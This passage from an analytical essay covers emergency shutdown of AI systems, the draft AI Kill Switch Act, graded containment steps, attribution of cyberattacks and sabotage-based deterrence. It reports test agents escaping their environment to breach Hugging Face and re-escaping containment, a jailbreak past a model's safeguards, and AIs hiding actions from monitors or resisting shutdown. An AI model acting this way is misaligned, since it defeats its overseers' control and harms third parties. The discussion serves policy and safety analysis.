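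Customers can also add to the harm. On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate a month later that staff had closed all 5,500 miles of pipeline in little more than an hour to keep the attack from spreading to the pipeline's controls. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached those controls, and the company restarted the line on 12 May.

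Drivers queued to fill their tanks and spare containers without waiting to see how long supplies would last. At the peak, about 16,000 filling stations had no fuel, according to the price-tracking firm GasBuddy. The closure would have caused some shortages anyway, but early buying probably emptied many stations that could otherwise have lasted until deliveries resumed. Filling up early, which newspapers called panic buying, was sensible for a driver who expected everyone else to do the same, much as the people on Oxford Street had reason to run when others did.

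Blount's decision is hard to fault given what he knew that morning. He could not yet rule out that the attackers controlled the fuel pipeline and could cause a spill or a fire. But he could not control how several million drivers would react to the news.

### What people do without an AI service

Italy was the first country to cut off a popular AI model overnight. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI on privacy grounds, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, where people store and share code.

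Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. Compared with the other users' output, that of Italian programmers fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians also turned to tools to get around internet blocks, which probably explains part of both the drop and the recovery.

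The second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and also measured the quality of their code. Its main result, quite different from the first paper's, was that less experienced programmers produced more and better work just after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT may have been holding the novices back. Quoting only the 50 per cent figure leaves out the larger study of the same event.

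Both papers describe a few days in spring 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that GitHub research on the ban compared only the four days before it with the four days after. People have since had much longer to become dependent on ChatGPT.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their writing. One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A few participants asked colleagues for help instead and found them more useful than the model. Ten volunteers with advance warning, most of them students, are a poor guide to how a bank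 would respond if it suddenly lost its AI agents, but the study does describe how users experience dependence.

The largest set of evidence comes from real outages. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of AI service failures that includes 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and a day, across 17 AI model developers, from January 2025 to October 2026. He matched them with records of people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see new programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new programs was about a third below normal. It was about as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs that were already running traded as usual.

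The delay was short because these traders used AI to write software and could finish it later. Blockchain trades happen too fast for a language model to take part in each one, so the outage did not interrupt any live decisions. The invoice agent makes live decisions all night, and nobody can infer the effects of losing it from a study in which the AI only helped write software.

Wu's result also implies that switching off an AI model will not stop a harmful program that the model has already written and released.

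### The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

Governments had little experience of ordering an AI model offline until 12 June 2026. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from providing two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

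Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) says the order followed about 24 hours of alarm. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the letter had not specified the security concern.

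No outsider has published a test that settles this, and both sides had strong reasons to present events in their own favor. The Pentagon had been quarreling publicly with Anthropic since March. Still, officials imposed a worldwide measure within about a day, without giving the company their evidence in writing, which makes this the closest of the 2026 AI cases to a panic response. Even if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, the order could have hindered the repair, because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models.

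Reports of the damage are mostly qualitative. The legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued the government and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allied countries whose cyber capabilities suffered, and the think tank CEPA argues that a measure meant to stop attackers hurt defenders. Rasser also warns that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models. That is plausible, but Fortune (2026) reported four days after the order that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a platform for using many models, so their lead there is not evidence that the shutdown made customers switch.

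Officials lifted the controls after Anthropic worked with them on safeguards. This fits the government's claim that something needed fixing, but it would also fit if the controls were a mistake that officials wanted to end without embarrassment.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, six weeks after that order and two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill specifically for shutting down AI. The details below come from a draft of 13 July, and later reporting on the introduced bill matches the draft's main terms.

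The secretary of homeland security would decide, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the bill might not cover a brand-new model, since it earned nothing the year before, though the secretary could change the definitions by rule.

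Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and once the secretary determined that one had occurred, she or he could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The grounds are:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
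- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting round a safety restriction.

These grounds differ widely in severity. One involves ten deaths, but the last two require no harm, so a coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor could qualify.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a model) and its operating data, and tell users about the order as far as practicable. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. A federal appeals court could review the order. Defying it could cost $20 million a day. The text sets no standard of proof and no expiry date for an order.

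A covered incident must also take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. This exclusion is part of the definition of an incident, so it limits the shutdown power as well as the duty to report. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered it. A lawyer could argue that it would have, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left their test environment. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency.

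At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill by the Republican senator John Kennedy (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

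Supporters argue that someone has to build an off switch before it is needed. "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch," said Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. Experience supports him, since Knight had no procedure for a runaway program, and a month after its models had broken out, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt all tests of one type. The bill would also replace improvised uses of export law with a defined power. It would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to a backup.

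Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. He objects to the bill's urgency more than to its content. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that models may one day be able to bypass the switch, and adds that the government would still depend on companies' cooperation. Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. A universal off switch would also be a tempting target for attackers, who could use it to cause an outage.

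The missing standard of proof seems to be the most serious weakness. In November 2026 a run of failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others. Officials investigated and concluded that the failures were not a cyberattack. A secretary who had the power to order a shutdown, faced questions from the press and feared missing a real attack might not have waited for that conclusion. Rasser wants a new law to require an emergency review within 72 hours and a written decision within 30 days, with orders lapsing if officials miss the deadlines. That would fix much of the problem, though some attacks last less than 72 hours.

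### When waiting costs more

These cases make hasty shutdowns look worse than they are, because people see the outage but not the harm it prevented. If the engineer had stopped a real theft at 2:20, she would still have had a few hundred angry customers and perhaps no proof that she had been right.

Delay is also especially dangerous with a system that can copy itself. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify. Switching off one data centre might be enough to stop it then. Later, the system could have copies on machines in many countries, and people could not quickly shut them all down. The attack on Hugging Face took under 13 hours, so a company that spent a day gathering evidence would still have been gathering it when the attack ended.

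The earlier threshold for acting also applies to the choice between shutting down now and checking first. Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm whether or not the danger is real, and an hour of checking would reveal the truth but let a real danger do 60 units of harm before the engineer shut the system down. If the probability of danger is above 1/61, or about 1.6 per cent, she should shut it down without checking first.

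The answer changes if she has a third option, suspending the agent for the hour at a cost of 0.05. At a probability of 2 per cent, the expected cost is 0.07 if the suspension works. If suspensions fail half the time, the expected cost is 0.67, which is still less than the cost of a shutdown. But at a probability of 5 per cent, the unreliable suspension has an expected cost of 1.6, and an immediate shutdown is best again. The case for immediate shutdown is therefore strongest when the danger is fairly likely and the milder step is unreliable. In July, OpenAI's rebuilt service failed to keep its agents off the internet, and they were back within days.

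Even drastic steps may not work against a hostile AI that has already spread around the world. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options for governments. They could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below. They could shut down the global internet. Or they could release other AI programs, either to hunt the rogue system or to multiply and use up the computing resources it needs.

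Vermeer doubts that any of these would reliably succeed, and he expects the first two to cause severe collateral damage. A pulse strong enough to disable the AI's computers would also damage power grids and communications, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. Shutting down the whole internet would be very hard, because engineers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. It would also cut off the services that people and governments need in a crisis. Vermeer is also unsure that digital vermin could compete with a rogue AI.

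Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure would affect billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical supplies. He would reserve it for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its future. He wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders it, but admits that such confidence may be impossible to get quickly. This unresolved conflict is a strong reason to act early, while the available measures still cost only thousands of dollars.

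### A graded shutdown

A graded response for the invoice agent could have five steps, from minor and reversible to drastic. The engineer could limit the agent's permissions so that it can read invoices but not send payments. She could isolate it by cutting its outside connections, pause it by freezing the program with its memory intact, or stop the service completely. Finally, the developer could lock the model's weights so that nobody can run, copy or alter the model anywhere.

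Suppose a real attack would cost $10 million if nobody did anything, and the company would bear the cost of each step even if the alarm were false. The figures below are invented, and each row includes the costs and savings of the earlier steps.

| Step | Total cost | Share of the loss prevented | Add this step if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | $2,000 | 40% | 0.05% |
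| Isolate | $8,000 | 70% | 0.2% |
| Pause all customers' agents | $18,000 | 80% | 1% |
| Stop the service | $68,000 | 90% | 5% |
| Lock the weights | $318,000 | 95% | 50% |

The last column is the extra cost of each step divided by the extra loss it would prevent. Isolating the agent costs $6,000 more than limiting its permissions and saves another $3 million if the attack is real, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 0.2 per cent. Comparing isolation with doing nothing would give a threshold of about 0.11 per cent, which is too low because limiting permissions would already prevent part of the loss. An executive who asks only whether a full shutdown is better than nothing will make the same error and shut down too readily.

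After a single flag from the monitor described earlier, the chance of danger is 0.94 per cent. That is high enough to justify limiting permissions and isolating the agent, but slightly too low to justify pausing everyone. Two independent flags raise the chance to about 47 per cent, which justifies stopping the service but is slightly too low to justify locking the weights. If the second monitor is only reacting to the same odd address as the first, the flags are not independent, and the engineer should go no further than isolating the agent.

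She will rarely have such exact numbers, so a plan has to specify the kind of evidence each step needs. One unexplained alert should be enough to limit permissions. To isolate the agent, she might need a sign that it is contacting something nobody authorised, which the first alert at 2:10 already provides. A pause for every customer should require a second source that does not depend on the agent's log, such as the cloud provider's traffic records. She should stop the service if she confirms that data or money has gone where it should not, or if the agent gets around the earlier restrictions.

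Locking the weights requires evidence about the cause as well as the danger. It makes sense if the same behaviour appears at several unrelated customers, which points to the model itself, or if someone or something is copying the weights. It would be useless against a thief who had taken over one customer's account. The invoice company probably doesn't hold the weights, so its plan needs a phone number at the developer that somebody answers at any hour.

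Before stopping anything, she should save the agent's memory, its logs and a list of unfinished tasks. These are easy to save during a pause, which is another reason to pause before stopping. OpenAI's containment in July followed roughly this order, from removing accounts to halting whole families of models.

The order of steps cannot be the same for every system. Gruetzemacher advises that an emergency cut-off should leave a system disconnected if the cut-off itself fails. That is right for an agent that handles invoices. But if an AI system controls a patient's medication, disconnecting it without a replacement could be the most dangerous step, as turning down the pumps was at Three Mile Island. Staff need a tested backup before they pause any part of such a system.

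One objection to a graded plan is that each mild step could warn a system that is actively resisting control and give it time to prepare for the next one. The plan can allow for this by letting people start at whichever step the evidence already supports. If the first thing the engineer sees is her agent copying itself to another company's server, she should skip the permissions step and stop it.

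## Retaliating against the wrong party

If the engineer pauses the invoice agent by mistake, she can restart it the same night, but a government that bombs the wrong country over a cyberattack can't undo the strike, and that country may retaliate. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players had to advise an American president before anyone knew who was responsible for such an attack.

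*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, each designed for 10 to 16 players. Across the four runs, 50 people played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first turn, an unknown attacker had taken over driverless cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power supply. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack and were now spreading through networks worldwide and seizing factories.

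The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. They regarded these plans as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation. Wrongly blaming China would therefore risk war with a nuclear power and lose the partner the players thought they needed against the real attacker.

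When the players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. But they also listed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, and the US government announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

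An exercise this small can't show how often real officials would blame China. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response, and only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, while the rest were analysts. The four runs used nearly the same script, so they are not four independent tests. Players may also have suspected an AI sooner than real officials would, because the designers had decided in advance that an AI was responsible and the series was called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The finding that the responses conflict is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how many players noticed the conflict.

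Acting on the most likely explanation is also dangerous. Suppose intelligence agencies estimate a 40 per cent chance that China caused the incident, a 35 per cent chance that a rogue AI did, and a 25 per cent chance that terrorists did. China would be the leading suspect, but there would be a 60 per cent chance that it was innocent.

### How investigators identify an attacker

Attribution, or establishing who or what caused an incident, often begins with network addresses. Attackers usually route their traffic through computers they have rented or broken into, so the first address tends to belong to another victim or a hosting company. Investigators ask the owner for records and work backwards, and each step may need a court order or a foreign government's help. They also compare the attacker's software with earlier samples, since programmers reuse code. Other evidence includes how the attacker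 paid for servers, what hours it was active and who stood to gain. Intelligence services sometimes have better evidence because they were already inside the attacker's network, but they seldom want to publish it.

Identifying an attacker can take weeks or months. The FBI blamed North Korea 25 days after Sony Pictures discovered a destructive attack in November 2014. Britain and the United States took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, malicious software that caused damage around the world in June 2017. Governments may know the answer well before they announce it. Still, an article in War on the Rocks points out that it is hard to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to support retaliation. The players in RAND's exercise had to give their first advice immediately.

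An autonomous AI agent makes most of these clues less useful. Stolen accounts lead to the people who lost them, and rented servers may lead to a stolen payment card. An agent works at all hours, so its schedule doesn't suggest a time zone, and it can write new code for each target. Identifying an open-weight model doesn't identify who ran it, because anyone can download one. There may also be no motive. Investigators who start by asking who stood to gain will probably suspect a hostile state, even if the cause was a badly isolated test, a possibility that Hugging Face did not consider in July.

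AI agents can also leave more evidence than human hackers. A company that runs a model for its customers may keep records of every request. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records nine days after the attack began, but both are American companies and had no reason to suspect each other of espionage.

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified American military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials wrongly suspected Iraq, and the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Before the end of the month, investigators had traced the break-in to two teenagers in California, who had help from Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old in Israel.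 The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise.

The intruders had used a badly protected provider that happened to be in the Gulf, and nobody had tried to frame Iraq. Officials were already expecting trouble from the region, so, like the crew of the Vincennes, they had a plausible enemy in mind before they had much evidence. But they kept investigating, and the United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions.

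Twenty years later, somebody did plant false clues. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software that researchers named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the organisers' Wi-Fi and website and stopped some visitors from printing tickets. Within days, different security companies found code in it resembling the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

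The evidence against North Korea seemed strongest. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools that built them, and the malware's header exactly matched that of a program by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. The security company Kaspersky then found that the header listed older tools than the ones that had built the code, so somebody must have copied it from the Lazarus program. About two weeks after the attack, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence blamed Russian military spies. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

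Bayes' rule shows how much the possibility of forgery weakens a clue. Suppose a certain header appears in 60 per cent of one group's attacks and, by coincidence, in 1 per cent of everyone else's. Finding it multiplies the odds that the group is responsible by 60. If one in five other attackers would plant the header deliberately, it appears in about 21 per cent of attacks by others, and the multiplier falls to about 2.9. Investigators therefore need to know how easily someone could fake each clue. AI will probably make faking easier, since a model can imitate a programmer's style on request.

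### When fear makes striking first look best

Governments may also retaliate too early because they fear what happens if they wait. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to, and the man may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

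The table gives invented payoffs for one side. The other side's payoffs mirror them.

| Our choice | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Strike | −20 | −60 |

Both sides do best if both wait. If the other side strikes with probability *q*, waiting has an expected payoff of −100*q*, and striking has an expected payoff of −20(1 − *q*) − 60*q*, or −20 − 40*q*. Striking therefore has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above one third.

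Suppose each side thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other has mistaken an accident for an attack and will strike regardless. That is below the threshold of one third, so a side that has seen nothing alarming waits. But if new weapons raise the loss from being caught waiting from 100 to 200, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. A 20 per cent chance is then enough to make each side strike, even if neither has seen anything alarming and both would rather have peace.

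Nuclear arsenals can reduce this pressure because the victim of a first strike can still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the cost of trying. The gain from success, *V*, must then exceed

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success, and more than 910 if the chance is 10 per cent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to build AGI lacks this deterrent because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser couldn't retaliate. That assumption is contestable, since the loser might still have working nuclear missiles.

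In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan explained that states break into one another's networks partly for defence, to learn what their rivals are planning. But attackers also need to break in long before they attack, because gaining useful access takes time. A state that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether it has found a spy or the start of an attack, so it may respond as if it were under attack. If an AI agent strayed from a test into a foreign government's network, that government would face the same uncertainty. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal in June 2026. Australia is an American ally, and a rival might have been much more suspicious of the same intrusion.

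### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It argues that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to dominate the world. Each would sabotage the other's project first, and because each knows this, neither would try to dominate this way. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

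The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project and might then covertly degrade its training runs, the long computations that produce a model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to help conceal sabotage.

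This cover helps a saboteur, but it also means an accidental failure can look like sabotage. Large training runs often fail. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly because of hardware faults. At that rate, a year of training would have about 2,800. If a rival caused ten more, only about 1 in 280 would be sabotage. But a government that has just received a threat may not consider that base rate. With nearly eight failures a day, one is bound to follow soon after any threat, and a serious one might look like the threat being carried out.

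A lab's accident could also look like an attack on somebody else's project. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, its government would have had good reason to suspect sabotage, and OpenAI would not have known at first that its own agents were responsible.

Critics doubt that states could see one another's projects clearly enough. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a scenario in which American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead. Washington begins its sabotage, although China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. States could also miss real progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms, which are harder to observe than data centres. Arnold also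 describes a spiral much like Schelling's, in which each side strikes because it expects a strike on its own project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that their plan would reduce the danger because states would discuss their limits in advance, agree on ways to inspect data centres and escalate step by step. They warn that a secretive race between well-defended projects would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation".

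In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that this plan is circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it expects to get inspections by making the threat. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, for instance at producing advanced chips or building large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily, though this would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

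Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a huge number of AI systems doing AI research without human help. They expect that this research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene. MIRI doubts that this line would work, because automation is advancing gradually and no single step would clearly cross it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. They note that American generals have never specified which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But rivals could have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, and a state is more likely to cross a vague line by accident.

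Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a country knows who fired missiles at it. But an AI could imitate another nation's hackers or attack without a human operator. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could prove who did it.

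That may be true for the state making the threat, but the state whose data centre has just failed still has to decide whether anyone attacked it and, if so, who. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that early sabotage could serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival recognises the sabotage. It might blame real sabotage on faulty hardware, or mistake a hardware fault for a warning.

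Sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, and that an AI developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In two series of tabletop exercises that MIRI mentions, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI calls this dynamic stable. The result is mildly reassuring about escalation, but it also suggests that sabotage would not stop either country.

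If covert methods fail, states may turn to more dangerous ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to spies and hackers, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A country might therefore decide that even digital sabotage was too risky, and a rival that expected this would not take a threat of sabotage seriously.

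*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI systems more resilient, so that a country can survive an attack and doesn't have to strike first. This could work because, in the payoff table, reducing the loss from being caught waiting from 100 to 50 makes waiting the better choice whatever the other side does. But MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against some kinds of protection because rivals might see them as an escalation. Fully pursuing either strategy would therefore weaken the other.

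### How people have responded to cyberattacks

Cyber operations have so far led to less escalation than these theories suggest. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) summarises two statistical studies that found no sign of escalation in response to real cyber operations. *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty* (Kaminska, 2021) examines why the United States tolerates cyberattacks.

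Public opinion probably does not push leaders towards war after most cyberattacks. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about nine versions of a hypothetical attack on an American power plant, combining three methods (hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) with three results (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). People were less willing to support retaliation against hackers than against conventional attackers who caused the same harm. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that the survey covered about 1,000 people. If each person read one version, about 110 people judged each, and any single percentage has a margin of error of about nine points. The overall comparison between hacking and conventional weapons is more reliable because it pools several versions.

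The reason for the difference is unclear. *Responding to Uncertainty* points out that people react to cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways. An article on the political science site Good Authority suggests that people might hold back because hackers are harder to identify, and because deaths from a failed water supply would come days after the attack. It adds that nobody had yet died as a direct result of a cyberattack, so respondents may have been unable to imagine how they would feel if thousands did.

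In another survey, 800 Americans chose how to respond to a cyber crisis. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent a minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18 per cent an escalatory cyberattack (The Monkey Cage, *Frankly, the United States is under attack*, 2018). In a related wargame, the players representing Beijing mostly preferred to wait and gather intelligence. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) draw on research of this kind and conclude that cyber operations offer states a way out of a crisis short of military force.

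Jardine, Porter and Shandler found in *Cyberattacks and public opinion* that doubt about the culprit also reduced support for retaliation among 2,025 American respondents. The effect depended on whom they suspected, however, and a long-standing rival was the exception. That is worrying because governments are most likely to blame such a rival too early.

Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that American casualties sharply increased support for retaliatory air strikes. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people television reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger drove that support more than fear did. The attack in RAND's exercise killed 26 people, so surveys that found a calmer public are a poor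 guide to how people would react to it. Leaders can also act hastily out of anger without feeling afraid, which does not fit the usual idea of panic.

Officials and soldiers may respond differently from the public. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in which some teams learned that their nuclear command systems were vulnerable to cyberattack and some received a secret way to hack the enemy's. Fear of their own weakness gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their own hacking and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. Fear had a less direct effect by encouraging players to let subordinates or machines decide on a launch.

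That finding fits the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964, in which American leaders felt sure of an attack that almost certainly never happened, and retaliated for it. North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer on 2 August. Two nights later, in bad weather, that ship and another reported a second attack. Their commander soon cabled that freak weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports, and he suggested a complete evaluation before anyone took further action. But officials in Washington believed intercepted messages confirmed the attack, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours. A historian at the US National Security Agency later found that its analysts had misread the messages.

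They also did it during a crisis, which is where the evidence for cyber restraint is weakest. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can release pressure in fairly peaceful times by giving leaders a non-lethal option, but that in an acute crisis the same capabilities may encourage leaders to strike first. They call this "escalation inversion". Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that no two nuclear powers of similar strength have ever used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and finds no research basis for confidence that such operations would be harmless. Calm responses to years of routine hacking are therefore weak evidence of how governments would respond when fleets are already moving towards Taiwan.

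Sukin and Hedgecock argue that retaliation is more likely but milder when an attack's sponsor denies involvement. If they are right, a government that wrongly suspects a rival might retaliate with something like a limited cyberattack. That would be better than a missile strike, but it would still give the innocent rival a real grievance.

Almost all of this evidence concerns intentional attacks. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, noted that relatively little research had examined how AI affects military decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a warning by the researcher Chris Meserole that if another country mistook an accident by a military AI system for aggression, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult. This is an expert's judgement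 rather than an experimental result, but there is good reason to take it seriously, because a government would call the incident an accident whether its AI had malfunctioned or it had ordered an attack. The statement alone would therefore provide almost no evidence either way. To be believed, an innocent government would have to give its rival records that a guilty one would want to hide, possibly within hours, even though the rival could use them to find weaknesses in its systems.

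## Withholding information, and the rumours that follow

A company with a misbehaving AI system has the wrongly accused government's problem on a smaller scale, because it would often rather not tell the people who could correct its mistakes. The invoice company might tell nobody about the 2:10 alert until noon for any of four reasons.

A company's staff may not yet know what happened, and may want to understand a strange internet address before they mention it. This caution can delay the explanation. For example, a customer who moved to a new accounting system the day before might be able to explain the address in a two-minute phone call.

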